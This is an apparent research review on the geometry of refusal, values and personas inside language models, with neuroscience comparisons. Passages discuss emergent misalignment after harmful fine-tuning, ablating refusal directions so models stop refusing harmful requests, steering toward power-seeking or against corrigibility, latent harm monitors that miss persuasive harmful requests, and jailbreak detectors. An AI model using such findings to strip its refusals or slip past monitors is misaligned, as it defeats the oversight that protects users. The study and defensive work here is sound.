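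A rival explanation is that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked fine-tuned models to answer questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful training, the models gave more extreme answers and were less consistent when asked the same question again as the same character. This is compatible with Nadaf's experiments if training strengthens one persona so much that it affects all the others. But it would be misleading to say that such a model has simply switched from a good character to a bad one.

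### Whether separately trained models share a mechanism

Nadaf compared three models that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and found that they had changed in much the same direction. The average similarity between their shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. This doesn't prove that the models share a mechanism, because different components could write to the same direction.

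Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5 3B fine-tuned on the same three subjects. For each version, they copied one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation towards a misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. If each top five were drawn at random from the 368 heads tested, the expected number of heads in all three would be 5³/368², or about 0.001.

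They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Swapping the three common heads between versions also preserved most of their effect on which of two prepared answers a model preferred. These heads clearly contribute to misalignment, but the three versions are less independent than they seem. All of them started from the same model, which may have had only a few heads that could contribute in this way. The team also estimated all three misalignment directions from the same answers, which the medical version had written. The replacement test used only nine prompts. The results support a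 shared mechanism within one model family, but substantial misalignment remained in every version, especially the medical one.

### Value, style or knowledge of values

Style is easy to mistake for a value. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) takes two directions for a trait from the same scenarios, one from the tokens of the model's reasoning and one from the tokens of its reply. It reports that, for willingness to take physical risks, steering with either direction led the model to choose the higher platform for a swing. With the reasoning direction, the model explained why the larger arc was worth the uncertainty. With the reply direction, it described the thrill of the jump but gave no reason for its choice. For another trait, yielding to pressure, the two directions led to different choices. These are single examples, but they suggest that averaging over replies can produce a direction that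 captures a style of writing instead of a reason for acting.

To estimate how much of the persona subspace was style, Nadaf built a second subspace from contrasts in writing style. The two overlapped by 0.18, compared with 0.0016 expected by chance, so by this measure about four fifths of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. Keeping the words of the reply identical probably reduced the overlap, and studies of values could use the same precaution.

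Another test is whether the directions for different values reproduce the relationships between those values. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 20 values spaced 18° apart. If directions follow this circle, their cosine similarity should be 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five places apart and −1 for opposites. In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, difference-in-means vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with these predictions, and the best method, which used a sparse autoencoder, reached 0.51. Methods that optimised a vector to produce the desired output steered about as well, but their correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12.

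Han and colleagues also found that their shared axes roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, while the difference axes did not, so the shared axes probably capture more than style or obedience. But a model could represent how human values are related without having those values itself. Results from Abootorabi and colleagues favour this interpretation. The match with Schwartz's circle was stronger in the base model, which has not been trained to adopt a particular character, than in the chat version, where the best correlation was 0.33.

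A direction for a value that a model holds should also help predict the model's choices. Liu and colleagues tested this by training four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values and two training methods, and measuring the effect on all 66 values in their set. They expressed each effect as a share of the possible change. For example, if training on fairness raises a model's adherence to honesty from 0.6 to 0.7, the score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. They then checked whether values with more similar vectors before training had larger effects on each other.

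The best activation-based vectors had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions. No such method could exceed about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but the effects of training are not. The team also trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values and put words that violated those values into its replies. Models whose six values had more similar persona vectors were better at returning to those values, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions was not significantly related to this ability.

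These tests measured what the models chose when values conflicted, rather than how a judge rated their tone. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank, so a developer could not safely rely on it to predict how training would affect a particular value. But the written descriptions predicted almost nothing, which suggests that the activations carry information about a model's choices beyond what the names of the values mean.

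## The case for subspaces, cones and curved surfaces

A direction can control a behaviour and still leave out much of how a model represents it. Suppose two requests produce the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1). Both project to 3 on the first axis, so a method that measures only that axis can't distinguish them. If the first number determines whether the model refuses, and the second determines whether the reason it gives is danger or lack of knowledge, the better unit is the plane containing both axes. Researchers who favour larger units can therefore accept that Arditi and colleagues found a real refusal direction and still regard it as one part of a larger structure.

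One reason to expect subspaces is that many features exclude one another. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. A model can represent such features with overlapping directions without confusing them, because only one is active at a time. Features that often occur together need directions closer to perpendicular. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a toy network to compress 40 features into 12 numbers. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature in each group active at a time. The network represented each group in its own five-dimensional subspace, perpendicular to the other. Each subspace acted like a variable whose possible values were the features in its group.

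The same idea had some success in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Huang and Hahn divided its activations into subspaces without using labels, then patched them in tasks whose mechanisms other researchers had worked out. If a subspace holds one variable, the effect of changing that variable should be concentrated in that subspace. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (fully concentrated), their subspaces averaged 0.71 and random ones 0.21. Reasons for refusing fit the theory less well because a request can be both harmful and too vague to answer. Refusal therefore needs separate evidence.

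### Cones of refusal directions

The best-known evidence comes from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), which studied 2024 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. To count as a refusal direction, a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely as more of it was added, and removing it had to reduce refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones. In every model, the researchers found concept cones of up to five dimensions whose directions meet both conditions.

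They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect. Effectiveness fell faster as dimensions were added in small Qwen models than in large ones, perhaps because the large models' wider residual streams have room for more directions. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell markedly beyond four dimensions.

Part of this result could occur even if refusal depended on one number. Suppose only the projection onto r = (1, 0) matters. The perpendicular vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both have a projection of 0.71 onto r, and every unit vector between them has a larger one. Adding any of these vectors would increase refusals, so a one-dimensional mechanism would produce a two-dimensional cone. In five dimensions, the edges of such a cone would each have a projection of 1/√5, or about 0.45, so adding them would have the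 weakest effect. The edges of the measured cones also tended to fail first.

The effects of removal are harder to explain this way. If all the relevant activity lies along r, removing an edge of the five-dimensional cone takes away only a fifth of that activity. A model close to its refusal threshold might still change its answer, but in most cases it should still refuse. The effects of removal are therefore better evidence for several dimensions than the effects of addition, provided the directions are separate.

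### Perpendicular directions that interact

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because a later layer can read one and write along the other. For example, a layer that adds the first coordinate to the second turns the activation (2, 1) into (2, 3). If a researcher removes the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the layer leaves it unchanged. The output's projection onto the second direction is then 1 instead of 3.

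Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen in real models. They took the difference-in-means direction for refusal and a second refusal direction perpendicular to it, and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it over a set of layers if, at every layer ℓ,

cos(h(ℓ), λ) = cos(h(ℓ) after removing μ, λ),

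and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. In words, removing one direction does not change how strongly the other is present in the activations at any of these layers.

The team found several refusal directions that nearly met this standard. Each had more effect than a random vector, though each additional direction was usually weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several at once reduced refusals more than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar gain. If the independent directions all captured the same signal, removing more of them should not have reduced refusals much further either.

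This is good evidence that these models have more than one internal route to refusal, but the routes may converge later. Representational independence concerns how strongly a direction is present, so two independent directions could still contribute to the same decision. Wollschläger and colleagues also fitted all the directions to the same target replies, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

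Their work also helps explain why removing the difference-in-means direction lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. In Gemma 2 9B, removing that direction lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing a single fitted direction lowered it only to 56.7. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from removing something other than refusal that the difference-in-means direction also captures.

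### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

If refusal occupies a subspace, different reasons for refusing might lie along different directions within it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a difference-in-means direction for each of its 11 kinds of non-compliance, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Refusals on grounds of safety or content policy formed one cluster, and refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities formed another.

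Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had much the same result. The test used 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. By design, the unsteered models refused half of each group. With steering, Gemma refused 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of those it should answer, whichever direction the researchers added. Steering this strong makes the model refuse nearly everything, which hides any differences between the directions, but weaker steering produced broadly the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals.

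Directions this different can still cause refusal through one shared component. If 11 directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with each of them. Pushing the activation one unit along any of the 11 moves it 0.74 units along the direction of the average. If later layers trigger refusal whenever that shared component is large enough, a large enough push along any of the 11 will produce a refusal.

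Removing a direction revealed more of the structure than adding one. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the refusal rate stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for requests that were unclear, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. Those refusals must partly depend on something else. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds had a much broader effect, and removing it eliminated 81% of Gemma's refusals in a pooled test.

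However, the pooled test fits poorly with the other result. Removing the safety direction eliminated only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the pooled test, which is surprising if that direction controls the safety refusals in the pool. Differences between the two sets of prompts may explain the mismatch. The evidence for a shared component is stronger than the evidence about exactly which refusals each direction controls.

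Sparse autoencoders gave similar results in Gemma and Llama. A small core of latents was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number were active in only one or a few. The specialised latents seemed to affect how a model refuses. Some accompanied short expressions of confusion, and others accompanied legal disclaimers. Steering also changed the style of refusals. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't human, and the direction for incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand.

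### Harmfulness and refusal

A model might answer a request that it represents as harmful, or refuse one that it represents as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for these cases by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

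At the end of the request, the model's internal representations were grouped by whether the request was harmful, but by the end of the prompt they were grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests at the first position and harmless requests that it answered at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

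Adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Their summary says that steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

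The opposite effects are good evidence of two different directions, but weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so a strong push towards refusing could produce that answer even if the judgement had changed.

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B they are closely aligned in the middle of the network and furthest apart in late layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also reports a distinction between harmfulness and refusal in six newer reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. It finds that harmfulness remains decodable while the model reasons, but that the MLP blocks write refusal strongly only when the answer begins.

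The harmfulness direction would make a good alarm if a model still represented harm correctly when it failed to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such an alarm, called Latent Guard. On persuasively worded harmful requests to Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, at the same false alarm rate, the only monitors that beat the model's own refusals were ones tied to its decision to refuse. For each of three models, hundreds of persuasively worded harmful requests got an answer and passed both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3. Harmfulness and refusal may therefore fail on many of the same requests even if they occupy different directions.

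### Refusing on principle and not knowing

Studies disagree about whether a model uses the same direction to decline a harmful request and to admit that it doesn't know something. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found almost no similarity between the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. Removing the direction for declining harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 98% to 16%, while admissions of ignorance went from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

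*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two directions were most closely aligned. The final set of prompts contained 213 closely matched groups of four. In each group, one prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, and another for a real person's, which it shouldn't give out. Each of these had a nearly identical counterpart that the model could properly answer.

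The two studies report different similarities even for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. Aaliyan reports 0.12 at the layer with the strongest safety signal, and Son and colleagues report 0.71 at their chosen layer. The choice of prompts probably accounts for much of the gap. If safety prompts are about weapons and knowledge prompts are about history, the difference in topic can make the directions look less alike than they are. Closely matched prompts can make them look more alike than they are. Both edits replace an awkward target with an ordinary one, so the two directions may share that contrast as well as refusal.

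In the matched data, a probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues infer from this asymmetry that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component.

They split each direction into a shared part and a part specific to one kind of refusal. At the last layer, the shared part favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The differences between the specific parts separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what is currently available. Adding one of the specific parts also changed the reasons a model gave.

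Both results could be correct. Son and colleagues added directions, which generally increased both kinds of refusal, while Aaliyan removed one direction and found that the other kind of refusal survived. The 11 kinds of non-compliance behaved in the same way. Several directions may each be enough to make a model refuse, although no single one is necessary for all of its ordinary refusals.

### How a model words its refusals

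The clearest evidence that refusal has a second dimension comes from changing how a model words a refusal without changing whether it refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Gemma 2 9B declines both, but its replies to the second kind usually mention being a language model. The directions that separated each kind from ordinary questions were about 75° apart.

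The researchers then added the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests while the model was answering questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it began to give harm as its reason. The frequency of words and phrases from a list about dangerous or illegal content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, it was between 1.13 and 2.16.

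The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests raised remarks about being an AI from 0.21 to only 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the harm direction carries information about both the type of request and the vocabulary of refusal, while the direction for questions about the model mainly identifies the type of request.

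Each of these measurements used only ten prompts, in a model from 2024, although a smaller Gemma model gave a similar result for the harm direction. Even so, the experiment meets the requirement that an extra dimension explain something, because a single number for how strongly the model refuses would miss the change from one stated reason to another. The experiment doesn't show whether the stated reason played any part in the decision. When the researchers strengthened latents associated with harm during ordinary questions, the model sometimes declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that doing so was "potentially dangerous", though it had presumably not identified any real danger.

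### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

Unlike subspaces and cones, which are flat or have flat sides, a manifold can bend, so there is more than one sensible way to count its dimensions. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, explains the difference with a sheet of paper folded into a crane. The sheet is still a two-dimensional surface, and two coordinates are enough to locate a word printed on it. But the crane takes up three dimensions, and all three are needed to locate its wings.

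A surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to give a position on it. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of two.

Grid cells in rats fire at regularly spaced locations, so their joint activity repeats when the animal moves far enough in either of two directions. Activity that repeats in this way can be mapped onto a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Perich describes recordings of more than 100 neurons in which the activity mostly occupied about six dimensions and, within those, lay on a two-dimensional torus. Position on the torus was enough to decode the animal's location accurately. The six-dimensional description is still useful because other brain regions receive the activity in that form.

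Language models contain similar structures. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, though it receives text only as tokens. The researchers averaged its activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them.

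A linear probe alone would not have revealed the curve, even though it explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. A probe can predict a value accurately from one direction even when the model represents that value along a curve, just as height is enough to work out how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase.

The curve also affects what the model does. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly changed the model's predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the average activation for one count with that for another changed when the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise between a straight line of limited length, on which 150 counts would be hard to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would take up far too many dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps distant counts well separated.

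A curved representation can also be described in other ways. The team found ten latents that together traced the curve closely, each active over a range of counts. One responded to about 35–55 characters and another to 45–65. The curve is the simpler description, but the researchers could fit it only because they knew the variable was a character count. No one knows how to put values on a scale, and the researchers note that fitting a curve is much harder for concepts of that kind.

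### Steering along a curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tests whether straight-line steering goes wrong when activations lie on a curve. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, then fitted one curve to its activations and another to its answer probabilities. Distances along the two curves corresponded closely, with correlations of 0.89 or higher. Straight-line distances between activations corresponded less closely, with a correlation of only 0.36 for ages.

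Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday made the model's answer pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving in a straight line made the answer jump between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint the model sometimes favoured an unrelated word. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem in a task where a model predicted numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. Steering in a straight line to shift the average also made the predictions too spread out, while steering along the curve kept their shape.

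These tasks have known answers in a known order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need the labelled averages, but it too tests the method on a standard set of four arithmetic tasks. The case for curved steering is therefore strong for quantities such as dates and ages, but mostly untested beyond them.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing it on values. The paper compares straight and curved steering in two small models from 2024, using multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction). The table shows the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matched the trait.

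| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |

Curved steering won seven of these eight comparisons. It won only three, lost four and tied one when the models wrote free-form replies with a particular tone, such as humour or rudeness. Straight steering barely affected Phi on the multiple-choice questions, so a poor choice of layer or strength might explain part of the gap.

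Better control from curved steering does not show that the traits themselves are curved. Raval and colleagues found that different clusters of activations needed different steering directions, and their curved method adjusts its steering accordingly. A set of straight directions, one for each cluster, might do the same. They also measured curvature by dividing distances along a fitted surface by straight-line distances in an autoencoder's compressed coordinates. A flat surface would score 2 if the autoencoder halved every distance, so a high score could reflect a change of scale rather than curvature.

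### Whether any value or refusal needs a curve

Nobody has yet shown that a value or a refusal needs a curved description. The results on refusal require several directions, but a flat subspace or a cone can explain all of these results. For values, there is evidence that a curved method sometimes steers better, but this doesn't show that a curved description is necessary.

Han and colleagues found shared axes that roughly reproduced the circle in Schwartz's theory of values, and two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variation among those axes. The circle consists of directions that were each computed separately, and it lies in a flat plane. The result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it does not show that the model's activity stays on the circle.

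Values can be mixed in a way that weekdays normally aren't. A question about dates normally has one day as the answer, so a state halfway between Monday and Thursday would be of little use to the model. But a person can care about both tradition and novelty, and a reply can reflect a compromise between them. In a flat plane, a mixture of two opposing values would lie near the centre, and it might be an ordinary state.

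Researchers could test this by steering a model from one value to an opposing one, both straight through the centre and around the circle. If only the straight route led to incoherent replies or to choices the model never makes on its own, that would be evidence for a curve. If the straight route produced sensible compromises, the plane would be enough.

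## The case for trajectories across tokens and layers

Supporters of trajectories argue that a behaviour is a process, and that a direction, plane or curve describes only one moment of it. A researcher who measures only one token at one layer may do so before the decision forms or after most of the evidence for it has faded.

Neuroscientists who make this argument usually describe the brain as a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and any outside input. Take the rule x → 0.5x + 1. Starting from 6, it gives 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching 2. At 2 nothing changes, so 2 is a fixed point. It is also an attractor, because nearby states move towards it. The rule x → 2x − 2 also has a fixed point at 2, but a state that starts at 2.1 moves to 2.2, 2.4 and 2.8, so this fixed point repels nearby states. An attractor can also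 be a whole line. Nearby states move towards the line, and a state on the line stays where it is, so its position can store a quantity, such as the evidence gathered so far.

### Rotations in motor cortex

Georgopoulos based his population vector on the assumption that each cell in the motor cortex has a preferred direction. But in 2012, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* that a cell's preferences while a monkey prepared to reach barely predicted its preferences during the reach. Many cells reversed their preferred direction partway through.

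The team analysed 469 single neurons from four monkeys, along with 364 recordings from implanted electrode arrays. Each dataset covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach. They reduced the population's activity x to six principal components and fitted the rule

dx/dt = Mx,

where they restricted M to matrices that produce pure rotation. They then looked at the plane in which the rotation was strongest. Over 200 milliseconds, the state turned the same way for every kind of reach, even for reaches in opposite directions, and the monkey's preparation set the starting point. This one plane held 28% of the variance on average.

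Rotation explains the puzzling cells. Suppose the population's state is (1, 0) before reach A and (0, 1) before reach B, and that both states then rotate anticlockwise. A cell that follows the first coordinate is more active for A before the rotation. After half a turn, the states are (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the cell's preference has switched to B even though it still follows the same coordinate. If the starting states for many reaches are spread evenly around a circle, the cell's activity before the rotation has zero correlation with its activity a quarter-turn later.

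Neither simulated cells tuned to the arm's velocity nor the recorded muscles produced consistent rotations, but Churchland and colleagues could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle almost perfectly by adding two rotations of fixed speed. The speed of rotation was similar for fast and slow reaches, and only the rotation's size differed, whereas most theories of tuned cells would predict faster changes for faster reaches.

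Rotation alone is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) showed that velocity-tuned cells also produce rotations if they respond with different delays. They could favour a dynamical system over tuning only after a further test, which reassigned each neuron's activity to different reaches. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in the somatosensory cortex, which processes sensations from the limbs, and in the motion of the arm itself. The dynamics may therefore involve the body as well as the motor cortex, although feedback from the arm can't explain the first 150 milliseconds or so, before the hand moves.

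### Ignoring the irrelevant feature

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied how the same input can lead to different choices. Two monkeys watched coloured dots drift across a screen, then looked at one of two targets to report either the dots' direction or their colour, depending on a cue. The researchers analysed 388 single cells and 1,014 multi-units in and around a prefrontal area that helps to control eye movements. Individual cells typically responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, so their tuning did not reveal how a monkey ignored the irrelevant feature.

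The team therefore found an axis in state space for each of the four variables. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed activity further along the motion axis than moderate motion that it was supposed to report, yet only the moderate motion had much effect on the choice. So the brain didn't seem to be filtering out the irrelevant feature before it reached this region, as one popular theory held. The axes also pointed in nearly the same directions in both tasks, so the brain didn't seem to be redirecting its inputs either.

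To find another mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on similar tasks and located its fixed points. In each task, the fixed points formed a line attractor along the choice axis. When a pulse of input pushed the state off the line, the state returned at right angles to a direction they called the selection vector, which changed with the task.

Let the line attractor be the horizontal axis, and suppose a pulse of motion moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In one task the selection vector is (1, 1), and the state returns to the line at (2, 0). In the other it is (1, −1), and the state returns to (0, 0), so the pulse has no lasting effect. Immediately after the pulse, the projection onto the choice axis is 1 in both tasks. A probe for the choice at that moment would therefore not detect the difference, although a probe for the task would, because activity in the two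 tasks was also separated along the context axis.

The selection vector comes from the artificial network, and the recordings alone do not establish it. The colour results from the second monkey were ambiguous and could fit early filtering. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) later found that models whose recurrent dynamics changed with the task fitted prefrontal recordings as well as models that relied on subtle changes to the inputs. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) found that activity first accumulated evidence along a line and then rotated, so a single fixed choice axis is probably too simple.

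### What counts as time in a transformer

A brain changes continuously, but a transformer computes in discrete steps, and there are three ways to count them.

| Time | One step | Same weights at every step? | What enters from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | One layer's update to the residual stream | No | Information from earlier tokens, through attention |
| Tokens | One pass through the whole network | Yes | The prompt, then random choices among likely tokens |
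| Turns | One user message and one reply | Yes | Whatever the user writes |

Researchers often treat layers as time steps because each layer adds an update to the residual stream, much as velocity changes a moving object's position. But the weights differ between layers, so one layer may change a state that the previous layer left unchanged. A fixed point of a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the state is stable, and in a model with 32 layers the state has only 32 steps to settle.

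Generation is closer to recurrence because the model's output becomes its next input. However, the state grows with the text instead of staying a single vector, because each new token can draw on the keys and values of every earlier token at every layer. Over several turns, the user's input may outweigh the model's own dynamics. In the persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured, for example, a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message.

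### Following the residual stream through the layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) borrowed the neuroscientists' methods most directly. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B twice in each layer, at the last token of 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. When they plotted each coordinate against its own rate of change, each made 10.7 rotations on average across the layers, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. These rotations differ substantially from those in the motor cortex. Any quantity that repeatedly rises and falls traces loops when plotted this way, whereas Churchland plotted two separate patterns of population activity against each other.

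They also looked for attractors by moving the activations for one prompt to other points in the plane of the first two principal components. The later layers brought the state back towards its normal path most reliably after moves at layers 7, 15 and 23. After a move at layer 0, the state often ended far away, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the attractor-like behaviour is in the lower layers. Moves at layer 31 had the most drastic effect, but almost no layers remain after that to bring the state back.

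In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), the same researchers computed the Jacobian for each layer of three models. This matrix describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which correspond to rotations. This is not very surprising, because a matrix of the same size filled with independent random numbers from a normal distribution would have only about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so almost 99% would be complex.

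Multiplying the matrices together was more informative, because it showed how much of a small early change survives to the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the product had an effective dimension of about 7 out of 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, the figure was 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so the model learned part of this narrowing. But the directions in which one layer had its largest effects barely overlapped with those to which the next layer was most sensitive, which is evidence against a single smooth flow through the layers. The calculation also treated each token in isolation, so it left out attention between tokens, which is how a harmful word can affect a reply that begins much later.

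If the layers follow one rule, a single matrix should predict every step. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted such a matrix to Qwen2.5 3B as it processed exam questions. On five subjects, the matrix had an average relative error of 0.190, compared with 0.245 for predicting no change. Much of its accuracy therefore comes from the residual stream carrying its contents forward. The matrix did very well in the middle layers, but it failed at the first step and was less accurate at the last.

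The main directions of the fitted matrices also identified the subject of the questions. For 97% of 57 subjects, the directions from half of the questions matched those from the other half better than they matched any other subject's. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare these directions with each subject's average activation, which may identify the subject just as well without modeling any dynamics.

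### A refusal that forms before the last token

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, applied the idea to refusals by testing where in a request the activations can cause the model to refuse. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake. They then copied the activations at one token, over three consecutive layers, from the harmful run into the harmless one and checked whether the model refused. The activations before the word that differs are identical in both runs, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier text. Copying those activations therefore cannot have any effect, which provides a check on the experiment.

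Across 40 pairs, patching the activation at the harmful word caused refusals from the early layers onwards, as expected, since that activation carries the word. At the next token, patching had little effect in the early layers but the strongest effect of all in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens, moved to deeper layers, and partly recovered at the last token.

A follow-up with 160 pairs compared the two positions. In Llama 3.2 3B, patching a single token just after the harmful word caused refusals in more than 60% of cases at the best layers, compared with about 30% at the last token. When the team patched six tokens at a time, the last position produced slightly more refusals than the earlier one. They attribute this to the short prompts, whose last six tokens often include the ones just after the harmful word.

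Hu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its refusal immediately after the harmful word. In their main example, however, the token after the harmful word is the question mark that ends the request, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a request are grouped by whether the request is harmful, not by whether the model refuses it. The patch may therefore transfer the information that the request is about a bomb, and the model may form its refusal only later. Researchers could test this by prompting the patched model to name the topic of the request. If it outputs "a bomb", the patch has transferred more than a refusal.

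The team also built a detector for attacks that try to prevent refusals. It reads about 11 middle layers at every token, looks for patterns that span up to three layers and five tokens, and keeps the strongest match for each pattern. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing known attacks. For testing, they set its threshold to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which includes many harmless questions that look dangerous. The table shows the lowest detection rate, in percent, across three kinds of attack.

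| Model | Linear probe | Trajectory detector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.9 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2 | 85.4 |

Text added after a harmful request can change the activations at the last token but not those at the request itself, which is a good structural reason to look at early tokens.

Hu and colleagues also tested a difference-in-means direction at the last token, which detected at most 18% of any type of attack in Llama. But it also detected only 13% of plain harmful requests, even though the model refused about 97% of them. Because it missed most ordinary refusals, this detector is a poor test of the view that refusal is a direction.

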